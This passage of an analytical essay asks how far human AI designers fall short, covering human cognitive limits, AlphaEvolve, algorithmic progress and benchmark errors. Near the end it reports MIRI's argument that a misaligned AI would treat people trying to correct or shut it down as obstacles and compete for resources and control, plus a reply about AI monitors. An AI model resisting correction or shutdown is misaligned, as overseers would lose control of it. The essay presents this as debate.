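*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that this measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. Using a different method, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated a rate of 3 to 4 bits a second for the ability to select what to process. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that the rate rose with the difficulty of the task, which is evidence against a single fixed speed. In Case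 Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but thinks that unconscious ones such as walking could have much higher rates. Designing an AI system is mostly a conscious task, so the low figure is the relevant one.

At this speed, nobody could read a large network even if each number made sense on its own. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Reading a network of a trillion numbers, each stored in 16 bits, would take more than 500 such lifetimes. Developers have to rely on tests and on software that summarises the network, and they can miss whatever the summaries leave out.

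People also follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister doubt that a shortage of neurons explains this. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour, and the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first brains had to steer an animal along only one path, and that human thought inherited the restriction. If so, a mind with the same parts but a different organisation might follow thousands of lines of thought at once. That would leave a lot of room above human thinking, although such a mind would still have to combine its thoughts into one decision.

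### Judging one's own mistakes

In a study published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of quantities they didn't know. About 2% of the values should have fallen outside the ranges, but more than 40% did. An AI developer who was overconfident in the same way would stop testing too early and trust a test that found no problems too much.

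Feedback affects overconfidence much more than it affects the size of working memory. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on how people become experts, and describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning house because something about the fire seemed wrong. The floor then collapsed into a basement fire he hadn't known about. Years of fires had taught him what to expect. But people who practise without learning how well they did can repeat the same mistakes indefinitely. Sotala cites a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists judge well, while court judges, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers judge badly.

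AI researchers get quick feedback on some judgements but not on others. A developer who changes a training method can soon compare test scores, but one who predicts how a much more capable system will behave may not learn whether the prediction was right until somebody has built it. A smarter designer would lack this feedback too, and so could also be overconfident.

### Far above the best players

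Chess gives one of the clearest measurements of headroom. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent should score, on average:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. The leading chess programs are rated about 3600. With a gap of 700 points, the human would be expected to score between one and two points per hundred games, probably from draws. The comparison is rough because the programs earn their ratings by playing one another.

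Human Go players were also far below the best possible play. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and its successor AlphaGo Zero then beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years with nearly every advantage culture can offer, including written records, full-time professionals and a clear result after every game.

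In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games are a misleading guide to how far AI can surpass people. They think machines win at chess because people calculate slowly, and that calculating speed is irrelevant to most other work. They expect few real tasks in which AI will surpass people by as much. They also think humans are already close to the limit at forecasting political events and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

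A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog sums up its reply as the observation that every field has had geniuses who seemed to mark the limit of human ability until someone better came along. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a field has reached its limit, but it can't show how high that limit is.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is closer to AI research than chess is, and a computer can check a proof if it is written precisely enough. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers, normally takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49. For matrices of complex numbers, that record stood until 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs and a computer scores them.

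In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had, more or less on their own, solved problem 728 on a public list of Paul Erdős's questions. He added that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

Results like these set a minimum for the headroom in mathematics. They show that people had not made some discoveries that mathematicians can follow now that they have the answers. But a machine could make such discoveries by trying far more ideas than a person can, even if none of its ideas were better than a person's. To show that there is room for better ideas, a system would have to outperform people with the same number of attempts.

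### Persuasion at human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The middle column of the table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

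| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI systems' average.

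But the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

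Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than humans, from a quality superintelligence, which is vastly smarter at a similar speed. The AI systems in these experiments had an advantage only in speed. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

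*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion and forecasting as already false or soon to be, which is too strong for persuasion. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with an AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and conversations with professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly. Nobody in these experiments tried to persuade participants to do something clearly bad for themselves.

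The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Conversation doesn't look like a task that depends on superhuman speed, but speed seems to have accounted for most of the machines' lead.

### Forecasting and chance

Forecasting has a ceiling that no intelligence can remove. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the average score is:

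p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is what Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance it is 0.21, even for a perfect forecaster. The second term is the headroom, which they think trained people have already made small.

But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who notices an important fact in a million pages of local news may raise p from 70% to 95%, which lowers the first term from 0.21 to about 0.05. Sotala accepts that the world limits prediction, since small errors in measuring today's weather grow until a long-range forecast is useless. But he argues that humans aren't necessarily near that limit.

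In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). If the models' scores kept improving linearly, they would match the superforecasters' around November 2026. We can't infer much about current systems from scores this old. Even a tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully *better* than trained people, especially those working in teams.

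### Whether tools have already removed the limits

More generally, Narayanan and Kapoor, like Henrich, trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools more than to biology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people *using* AI. Where a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the part that needs speed and keep control of the whole system.

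This argument is strong for memory and speed, because notes and databases store what a designer can't remember and computers do the arithmetic. It is weaker for quality of thinking, because a researcher can't look up in a database which hypothesis to consider or which good result to distrust. An AI system might be able to advise on both, but the researcher then has to decide whether to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a human playing chess alongside a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. A developer who defers to one AI system about whether another is safe still needs a reason to trust the first.

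Studying a better performer doesn't always help either. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After eight hours, the debaters were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could have been due to chance. But they couldn't use the system while persuading anyone, so the experiment doesn't test the partnership Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

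The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He compares this to computers, any of which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. On this view, humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. Other minds could be faster than ours or remember more, but machines can give us more speed and memory, and no mind could have thoughts that we could never understand.

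Even if Deutsch is right, the condition about time and memory is very demanding. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per word. Someone doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word, and would have followed the network's rules without understanding them. Deutsch could answer that a person would look for a short explanation instead, but designers work to deadlines, and one mind may need a century to find an explanation that another finds in an afternoon.

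### A ceiling at language

Miles derives his ceiling on intelligence from evolutionary biology. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight major changes in how living things store and pass on information, the last of which was human language. Miles concludes that evolved intelligence has two ceilings. Before language, cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, which keeps their groups small and their intelligence low. After language, shared ideas hold large groups together, and he thinks this leaves natural selection nothing to act on. He therefore expects intelligent aliens to have an average IQ of about 100, the same as humans.

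Akbari and colleagues found signs in ancient DNA that selection was still happening long after people began to talk, which is evidence against the claim that it stopped. Ideas that hold a nation together don't stop genes from affecting how many surviving children people have.

Miles's argument is only about what evolution will produce. He says that humans are the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally", and he gives no reason why engineers couldn't go further. If he were right about evolution, that would strengthen the minimum claim, because every species that acquired language would stop evolving greater intelligence almost as soon as it had enough to start a civilisation.

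### How close the brain is to the limits of physics

Brains are slow compared with what physics allows. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, one two-millionth of the speed of light.

Yudkowsky also compared the heat brains produce with the least that physics allows. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates this minimum as 2.97 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. Yudkowsky estimated that each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, releases about 1.5 × 10^−14 joules, about five million times the minimum. He concluded that a brain of the same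 size and temperature could in principle run a million times faster and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

Jacob Cannell disputes this comparison in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), arguing that the brain is already close to the practical limit on useful computation per joule. The minimum of kT ln 2 applies to a bit that changes very slowly and unreliably, and a fast, reliable one takes much more energy. A synapse also does something closer to multiplying two numbers than to erasing one bit, and signals lose energy as they travel. If he is right, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement in hardware just to match the brain. Critics on LessWrong have challenged his figures, particularly for the energy lost in wires.

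In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. At the physical minimum energy per bit erasure, the brain's 20 watts could power 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. At 10^15 operations a second, the brain therefore uses 6.7 million times the minimum energy if each operation needs one erasure, but only 67 times the minimum if each needs 100,000. So Yudkowsky and Cannell can agree about the physics and still disagree about how far the brain is from the minimum, because they count the brain's work differently.

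Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, machines can think faster by using more power. Our ancestors had to find food for every watt their brains used. A 20-megawatt data centre uses as much power as a million brains, so with hardware only as efficient as a brain it could run a million minds, or perhaps fewer but much faster ones.

Faster thinking speeds up AI research only to the extent that thinking is what takes the time. If thinking takes a fraction f of a project and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

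1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Thinking a million times faster only doubles a project's pace if thinking takes half the time, but makes it nearly ten times as fast if thinking takes nine-tenths. The rest of the time is spent waiting for experiments, as Kelly would expect, though a designer with better ideas might need fewer experiments.

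## How people build AI systems and how much improvement they leave undone

People think slowly and have small working memories, so they probably couldn't write a mind line by line. AI developers instead set up a search that a computer carries out, so good design mostly means setting up the search well. Other people, and more recently AI systems, have since improved on the developers' choices, and these improvements are the best evidence of how much the original designers missed.

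### What developers choose and what training finds

The developers of a language model make four main choices. They choose the architecture, which is how the network's numbers combine, and the data the network learns from. They also choose the objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve, and the scale, which is how large the network is and how much computation to use on it.

Training starts with a network that produces nonsense and corrects it in small steps. In the first stage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. If the actual next token had probability p, the penalty, called the loss, is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of one sixteenth costs 4. The computer calculates how the loss would change if each number in the network were slightly higher, then adjusts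 them all at once:

new number = old number − (step size × slope of the loss)

Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages apply the same kind of correction to other objectives, such as solving math problems or producing answers that people prefer.

Developers don't write or choose the methods a network learns in training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimates the sum, another determines that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it incorrectly said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

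MIRI's *The Problem* describes modern AI systems as "grown", not designed. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that researchers designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. Developers don't design the network's inner workings, but the comparison understates what they do. Unlike natural selection, they have a result in mind, and they change the data or objective when they don't get it. Animal breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders wanted fast dogs and produced greyhounds without knowing anything about genes.

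### What experts got wrong about minds

Developers used to leave less to training. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that experts had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and methods that relied on large amounts of computation eventually did better.

Sutton's examples come from several fields. Many chess researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, and their successors abandoned these methods. Sutton attributes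 this pattern to researchers planning as if computing power would stay the same, when its cost was falling exponentially.

This history supports both sides of the argument about human designers. It suggests that people have poor insight into how their own minds work, but that they can build capable systems without that insight.

In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the successful systems still depended on a lot of human ingenuity. His main example was convolution, a design in which a network uses the same detectors at every position in an image. A network that learns to recognise a cat in one corner then doesn't have to learn this again for the other three. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution. So human insight contributes, but through a few general design choices that affect everything the network learns.

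Experts can get these few choices badly wrong. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on fewer tokens. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that most of any extra computation should go towards larger networks, and other companies followed similar advice. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at about the same rate. DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable numbers, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than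 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad test of knowledge and needed about a quarter of the computation to run.

This mistake was avoidable, because Chinchilla needed no new hardware or new kind of network. But people corrected it within two years. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues checked Hoffmann's result and reported that one of the three methods behind it contained faulty estimates, although their own analysis supported the advice to increase model size and training data together.

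### Algorithms that machines improved

AI systems have also found improvements that human experts missed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, improved on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. A person gives AlphaEvolve a simple working program and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly has a language model modify some of the best programs so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop as mimicking natural selection.

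*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system improved the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The table gives some of the results.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for a 3×4 matrix and a 4×7 matrix | 66 | 63 |
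| Multiplications for a 4×5 matrix and a 5×6 matrix | 93 | 90 |
| Multiplications for two 3×3 matrices | 23 | 23 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (less is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

Most of these gains are small. Mathematicians had also been using computer searches for years, so people did not set the previous records alone. They had little choice, because there are more possible methods for multiplying even 3×3 matrices than atoms in the universe, as a DeepMind researcher told Quanta Magazine in *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*.

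The best-known result, 48 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices instead of Strassen's 49, also needs a qualification. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already needed only 48. Each entry in the answer is a sum of products, and Winograd's trick handles two of the products with one new multiplication:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

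Each of the last two terms depends on only one of the matrices, so the computer can calculate it once and reuse it. This takes 16 multiplications for all the rows and columns. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs two more, for a total of 48.

Winograd's trick works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so people can't use the trick on large matrices by dividing them into blocks and treating each block as a number. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, and applying it recursively five times multiplies two 1,024×1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90. AlphaEvolve solved a problem that had been open for 56 years, but people already had another way to multiply 4×4 matrices of numbers with 48 multiplications.

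### Improving the machinery of AI

AlphaEvolve's engineering results are more relevant to AI design. Google's data centres use a formula to decide which machine should run each new job. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if it has spare processing power, which then goes to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this score, and the job goes to the machine with the highest one:

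score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula favours machines where the job would use both resources evenly. On average, it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power. The formula is short enough that any of Google's engineers could have written it, but it did better than the one they were using.

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to decide how to divide up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models. Its rule made the calculation 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. By the formula at the end of the last section, the calculation must account for only about 5% of training. The search took days. The paper says it replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced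 weeks. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but Google's other design software found the same waste independently.

Other systems have improved even more basic parts of computing. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* treats writing a sorting routine as a game in which each move adds one machine instruction and the player gains points for correct, fast results. Programmers had been working on sorting since the 1940s, yet the system shortened the routine for three items from 18 instructions to 17.

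People still had to define what counted as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one of the few accounts of this work, describes the months that experts using AlphaEvolve spent finding constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's designs also leave room for improvement. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

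### A learning rule that nobody wrote

AI systems can also take over part of designing the learning algorithm, the work that Hinton said people had done. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and uses an update rule to adjust itself. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, noted that researchers had found the existing rules by hand over many years. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, observe that researchers often borrow these rules from other kinds of machine learning, even though they are not the best choice for reinforcement learning.

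In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues replaced the handwritten learning rule with a second neural network. This network started with random numbers, so at first it was useless for training. The researchers used it to train many game-playing systems, measured how well they did, and calculated how to change the network so that the systems would do better. They repeated this until the network trained systems quickly and well. They also let each system make extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these anticipated large rewards or changes in how uncertain the system would be about its next action.

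The first version of the rule came from 57 Atari games. The researchers tested it unchanged on two sets of environments it had never encountered, with different images and controls. They produced a second version from all 103 environments and tested both versions on three more. Across the benchmarks, the learned rules beat or were competitive with the best handwritten ones, and performance improved as the researchers added more varied environments.

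This is stronger evidence about human design than a faster sorting routine, because the update rule affects everything a system learns. It is also a human achievement, since Sutton had recommended that researchers build in only the methods for making discoveries, and Oh and colleagues applied that advice to the methods themselves.

### Fifty-two times faster

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares people and AI systems on a small AI engineering task. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

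If these figures are right, a skilled person who stopped after a day's work would miss a further 13-fold improvement. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, using its own test. It also warns that the multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was and don't represent speed-ups in real training. Expert engineers have usually already removed the easy waste from important code, so AlphaEvolve's 23% is probably a better guide to how much that code can still improve. The human estimate also covers only one working day, and a person with a month might do far better than 4-fold.

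Anthropic's engineers also leave mistakes in important code. Claude now checks every proposed change to the company's code. When Anthropic ran the same check on older changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Anthropic describes the engineers who wrote that code as among the best in the world. However, checking someone else's work is easier than doing it, and the company already knew that these bugs had caused failures.

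### Three-fold a year

These are improvements to individual parts. To measure progress in design as a whole, researchers estimate how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance and how quickly that amount falls. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a t-year-old design needs g^t times as much computation as a current one. For example, if g is 3, a three-year-old design needs 3³, or 27, times as much.

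The 3-fold figure is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the computation needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that it had halved every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the current rate of improvement was about 4-fold a year.

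| Estimate | Gain per year | Extra computation for a three-year-old design |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 23 times |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 64 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 147 times |

The range is wide partly because small differences in the yearly rate compound. It is also hard to separate the effect of better designs from the effect of bigger ones, because developers rarely train an old design at a modern scale. Researchers have to estimate statistically how it would have performed. The answer also depends on the test, since a design that predicts text with less computation may not be equally good at writing programs.

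An even larger problem is that the gain from a better design can depend on how much computation the developer uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that as computation C grows, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 with an old design and C^−0.06 with a new one. To match the new design at computation C, the old one needs computation proportional to C^1.2, so the new design's advantage grows as C^0.2. If C becomes a million times larger, the advantage becomes about 16 times larger, even though the new design hasn't changed.

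*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, presents evidence of this effect. The rate Ho and colleagues estimated implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period on small models and added estimates for the rest, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. After allowing for scale, they could explain about 6,930-fold. Most of that came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

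So a person training small models would have gained only about 1.5-fold a year from better designs over those 11 years. This makes the earlier designers look less careless, because much of what they missed hardly mattered on the computers they had, and they could not have measured it there. The 27-fold figure also does not measure how much waste a cleverer person could have removed three years ago.

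### Children and language models

Children learn language from far less data than AI systems do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, including those in the poker experiments, on about 36 trillion tokens. If that is roughly 25 trillion words, the models had about 250,000 times as much language as a child. It is therefore possible to learn from data much more efficiently than current AI designs do.

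The comparison is unfair to the models in several ways. The psychologist Michael Frank suggests in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that children may start with some evolved knowledge of objects and people. They can also see and touch what adults are talking about, and adults respond to what they say. A language model learns mostly from text that nobody wrote to teach it. It also learns far more than a child's language, including the grammar of dozens of other languages and a good deal of law and medicine.

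BabyLM gives a better idea of how much of the gap comes from design. In the first competition, in 2023, entrants could use no more than 100 million words. On the competition's tests, which covered grammar and basic understanding of text, the winning models outscored some models trained on trillions of words, partly because they had a better architecture and partly because they went over the same text many times. In general they were nowhere near as capable as a child, but the result suggests that ordinary models need so much text partly because of how developers choose to build them. While text was plentiful and cheap, developers had little reason to use less of it, and many of them tried to reduce computation instead.

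### Mistakes in the tests

Developers judge most of these designs by benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored problems. If a benchmark contains errors, developers may keep a worse design or reject a better one. Two audits in 2026 found a surprising number of errors in benchmarks that experts had written with great care.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, each with tests that check whether a solution works. Human programmers screened the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that seemed faulty.

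FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Such errors are common enough that Anthropic expects models' scores on many benchmarks to level off below 100%. Even good mathematicians can make them, because a problem that takes an expert days to solve is also hard to check, and few people are qualified to check it. Checking will get harder as systems improve. While models were weak, a wrong answer in the key made little difference, because they failed those problems anyway. The errors became important only once models could give correct answers that the tests marked wrong.

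### Whether hindsight is fair

When a craft improves quickly, its earlier work looks incompetent. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work, but it pumped water out of mines better than anything else available. It would be odd to call Newcomen a poor engineer because James Watt later built a better engine. AI developers can make the same defense, since their systems work and much of the 27-fold improvement depended on experiments and computers that earlier developers didn't have.

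This is a good defence against the yearly efficiency figures, but in some cases the designers already had what they needed to do better. Gopher's designers could have trained a smaller model on more text. Google's engineers could have written AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula, and everything OpenAI's audit needed was available when the programmers first screened SWE-bench. How much the mistakes mattered varied a great deal. The known savings are about 1% of the total in engineering that many experts had already worked on, while the wrong choice of scale made a model four times larger than it needed to be.

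Another reply is that AI systems made many of these improvements by search, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of human intelligence. Search did matter, since AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues made it start from the same initial program every time instead of building on its earlier successes. But it also did worse when they used only a small language model, so the quality of the suggestions mattered too. An earlier Google DeepMind system needed millions of suggestions where AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. Both replies concern who could have found the improvements, not how much room for improvement there was. A designer who can test thousands of sensible ideas in a week is a better designer for many purposes, even if none of the ideas is brilliant.

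The history of the steam engine includes both kinds of progress. In the 1770s John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's engine by varying its parts and measuring the results. Watt did better by realising that the engine wasted heat by cooling its cylinder on every stroke, and adding a separate chamber where the steam could condense. Neither man knew how far an engine could improve. Sadi Carnot worked out the limit in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen built his engine.

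AI has no equivalent of Carnot's limit. Developers can compare a design with the next one, or with a child, but they can't calculate the least computation or data that a given ability requires. They can fairly be called poor designers in the sense that their systems work but use many times the computation or data needed, and they have no theory for calculating how many times. We can't yet say that they are close to the worst designers who could succeed, because the only other designers whose work anyone has seen are AI systems that people built. Every improvement described here also came from someone who had a score to improve, so these examples don't show how well people design things they don't know how to score.

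## Whether building such a system takes less ability than making it safe

Developers can score a system's speed or its answers to mathematics problems far more easily than its safety. They may therefore learn to build a smarter-than-human system before they learn to make it safe. The argument from poor design to catastrophe depends mostly on this possibility.

W, the lowest ability at which a species can build the system well, is too demanding a threshold for safety, because a wasteful system can still do what its developers intend. S is the lowest ability at which a civilisation can build a reliably aligned smarter-than-human system. S can't be lower than B, the ability needed to build a smarter-than-human system at all, or higher than W.

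### Two thresholds and a wait

Suppose that a civilisation's ability to do AI research rises by r points a year. If S is higher than B, the civilisation reaches B first and S some years later. To avoid building an unsafe system, it has to wait after reaching B:

wait ≥ (S − B) / r

Suppose, using invented figures, that B is 100 and r is 5 a year. If S is 120, the civilisation has to wait four years. If S is 101, the wait is about ten weeks, which ordinary testing before release might take anyway. If S equals B, there is no wait. So the pessimistic conclusion holds only if S is substantially higher than B and somebody builds the system before the civilisation reaches S.

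It takes only one impatient developer for the system to be built before anyone knows how to make it safe. If ten developers could build it and each is 90% likely to wait, the chance that all ten wait is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This assumes they decide independently. An enforceable agreement could make it much more likely that all ten wait, while a race in which one developer's decision to start prompts the others to follow could make it less likely.

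This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the species is. If building such a system takes less ability than making it safe, even a civilisation of geniuses will be able to build one before it can make one safe, as long as its ability starts too low for either and rises gradually.

Putting both thresholds on one scale is a simplification, because safety research and capability research are different kinds of work, and either could be ready first. We also can't predict when a society will solve a problem just from how much talent it requires of individuals. Newton's laws of motion probably required rarer talent than Newcomen's steam engine, yet they were published 25 years before the engine was built. Alignment could require better researchers than capability does and still be ready in time, if enough of those researchers started early.

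### From a fault to a catastrophe

An unsafe system causes a catastrophe only if it does harm that nobody can undo. MIRI argues that it would do such harm, and compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but never stops playing to win. A system that can finish long projects in the real world also has to get around obstacles. If its goal is wrong, people who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles too. Resources and control help with almost any goal, so MIRI expects such a system to compete with people for both, even without malice.

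Jakub Kraus reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the law and security publication Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). He objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In his view, companies could guard their systems better, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a powerful system writes. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents that could resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. That reply assumes alignment is hard, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that S is far above B.

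### Why safety may take more ability

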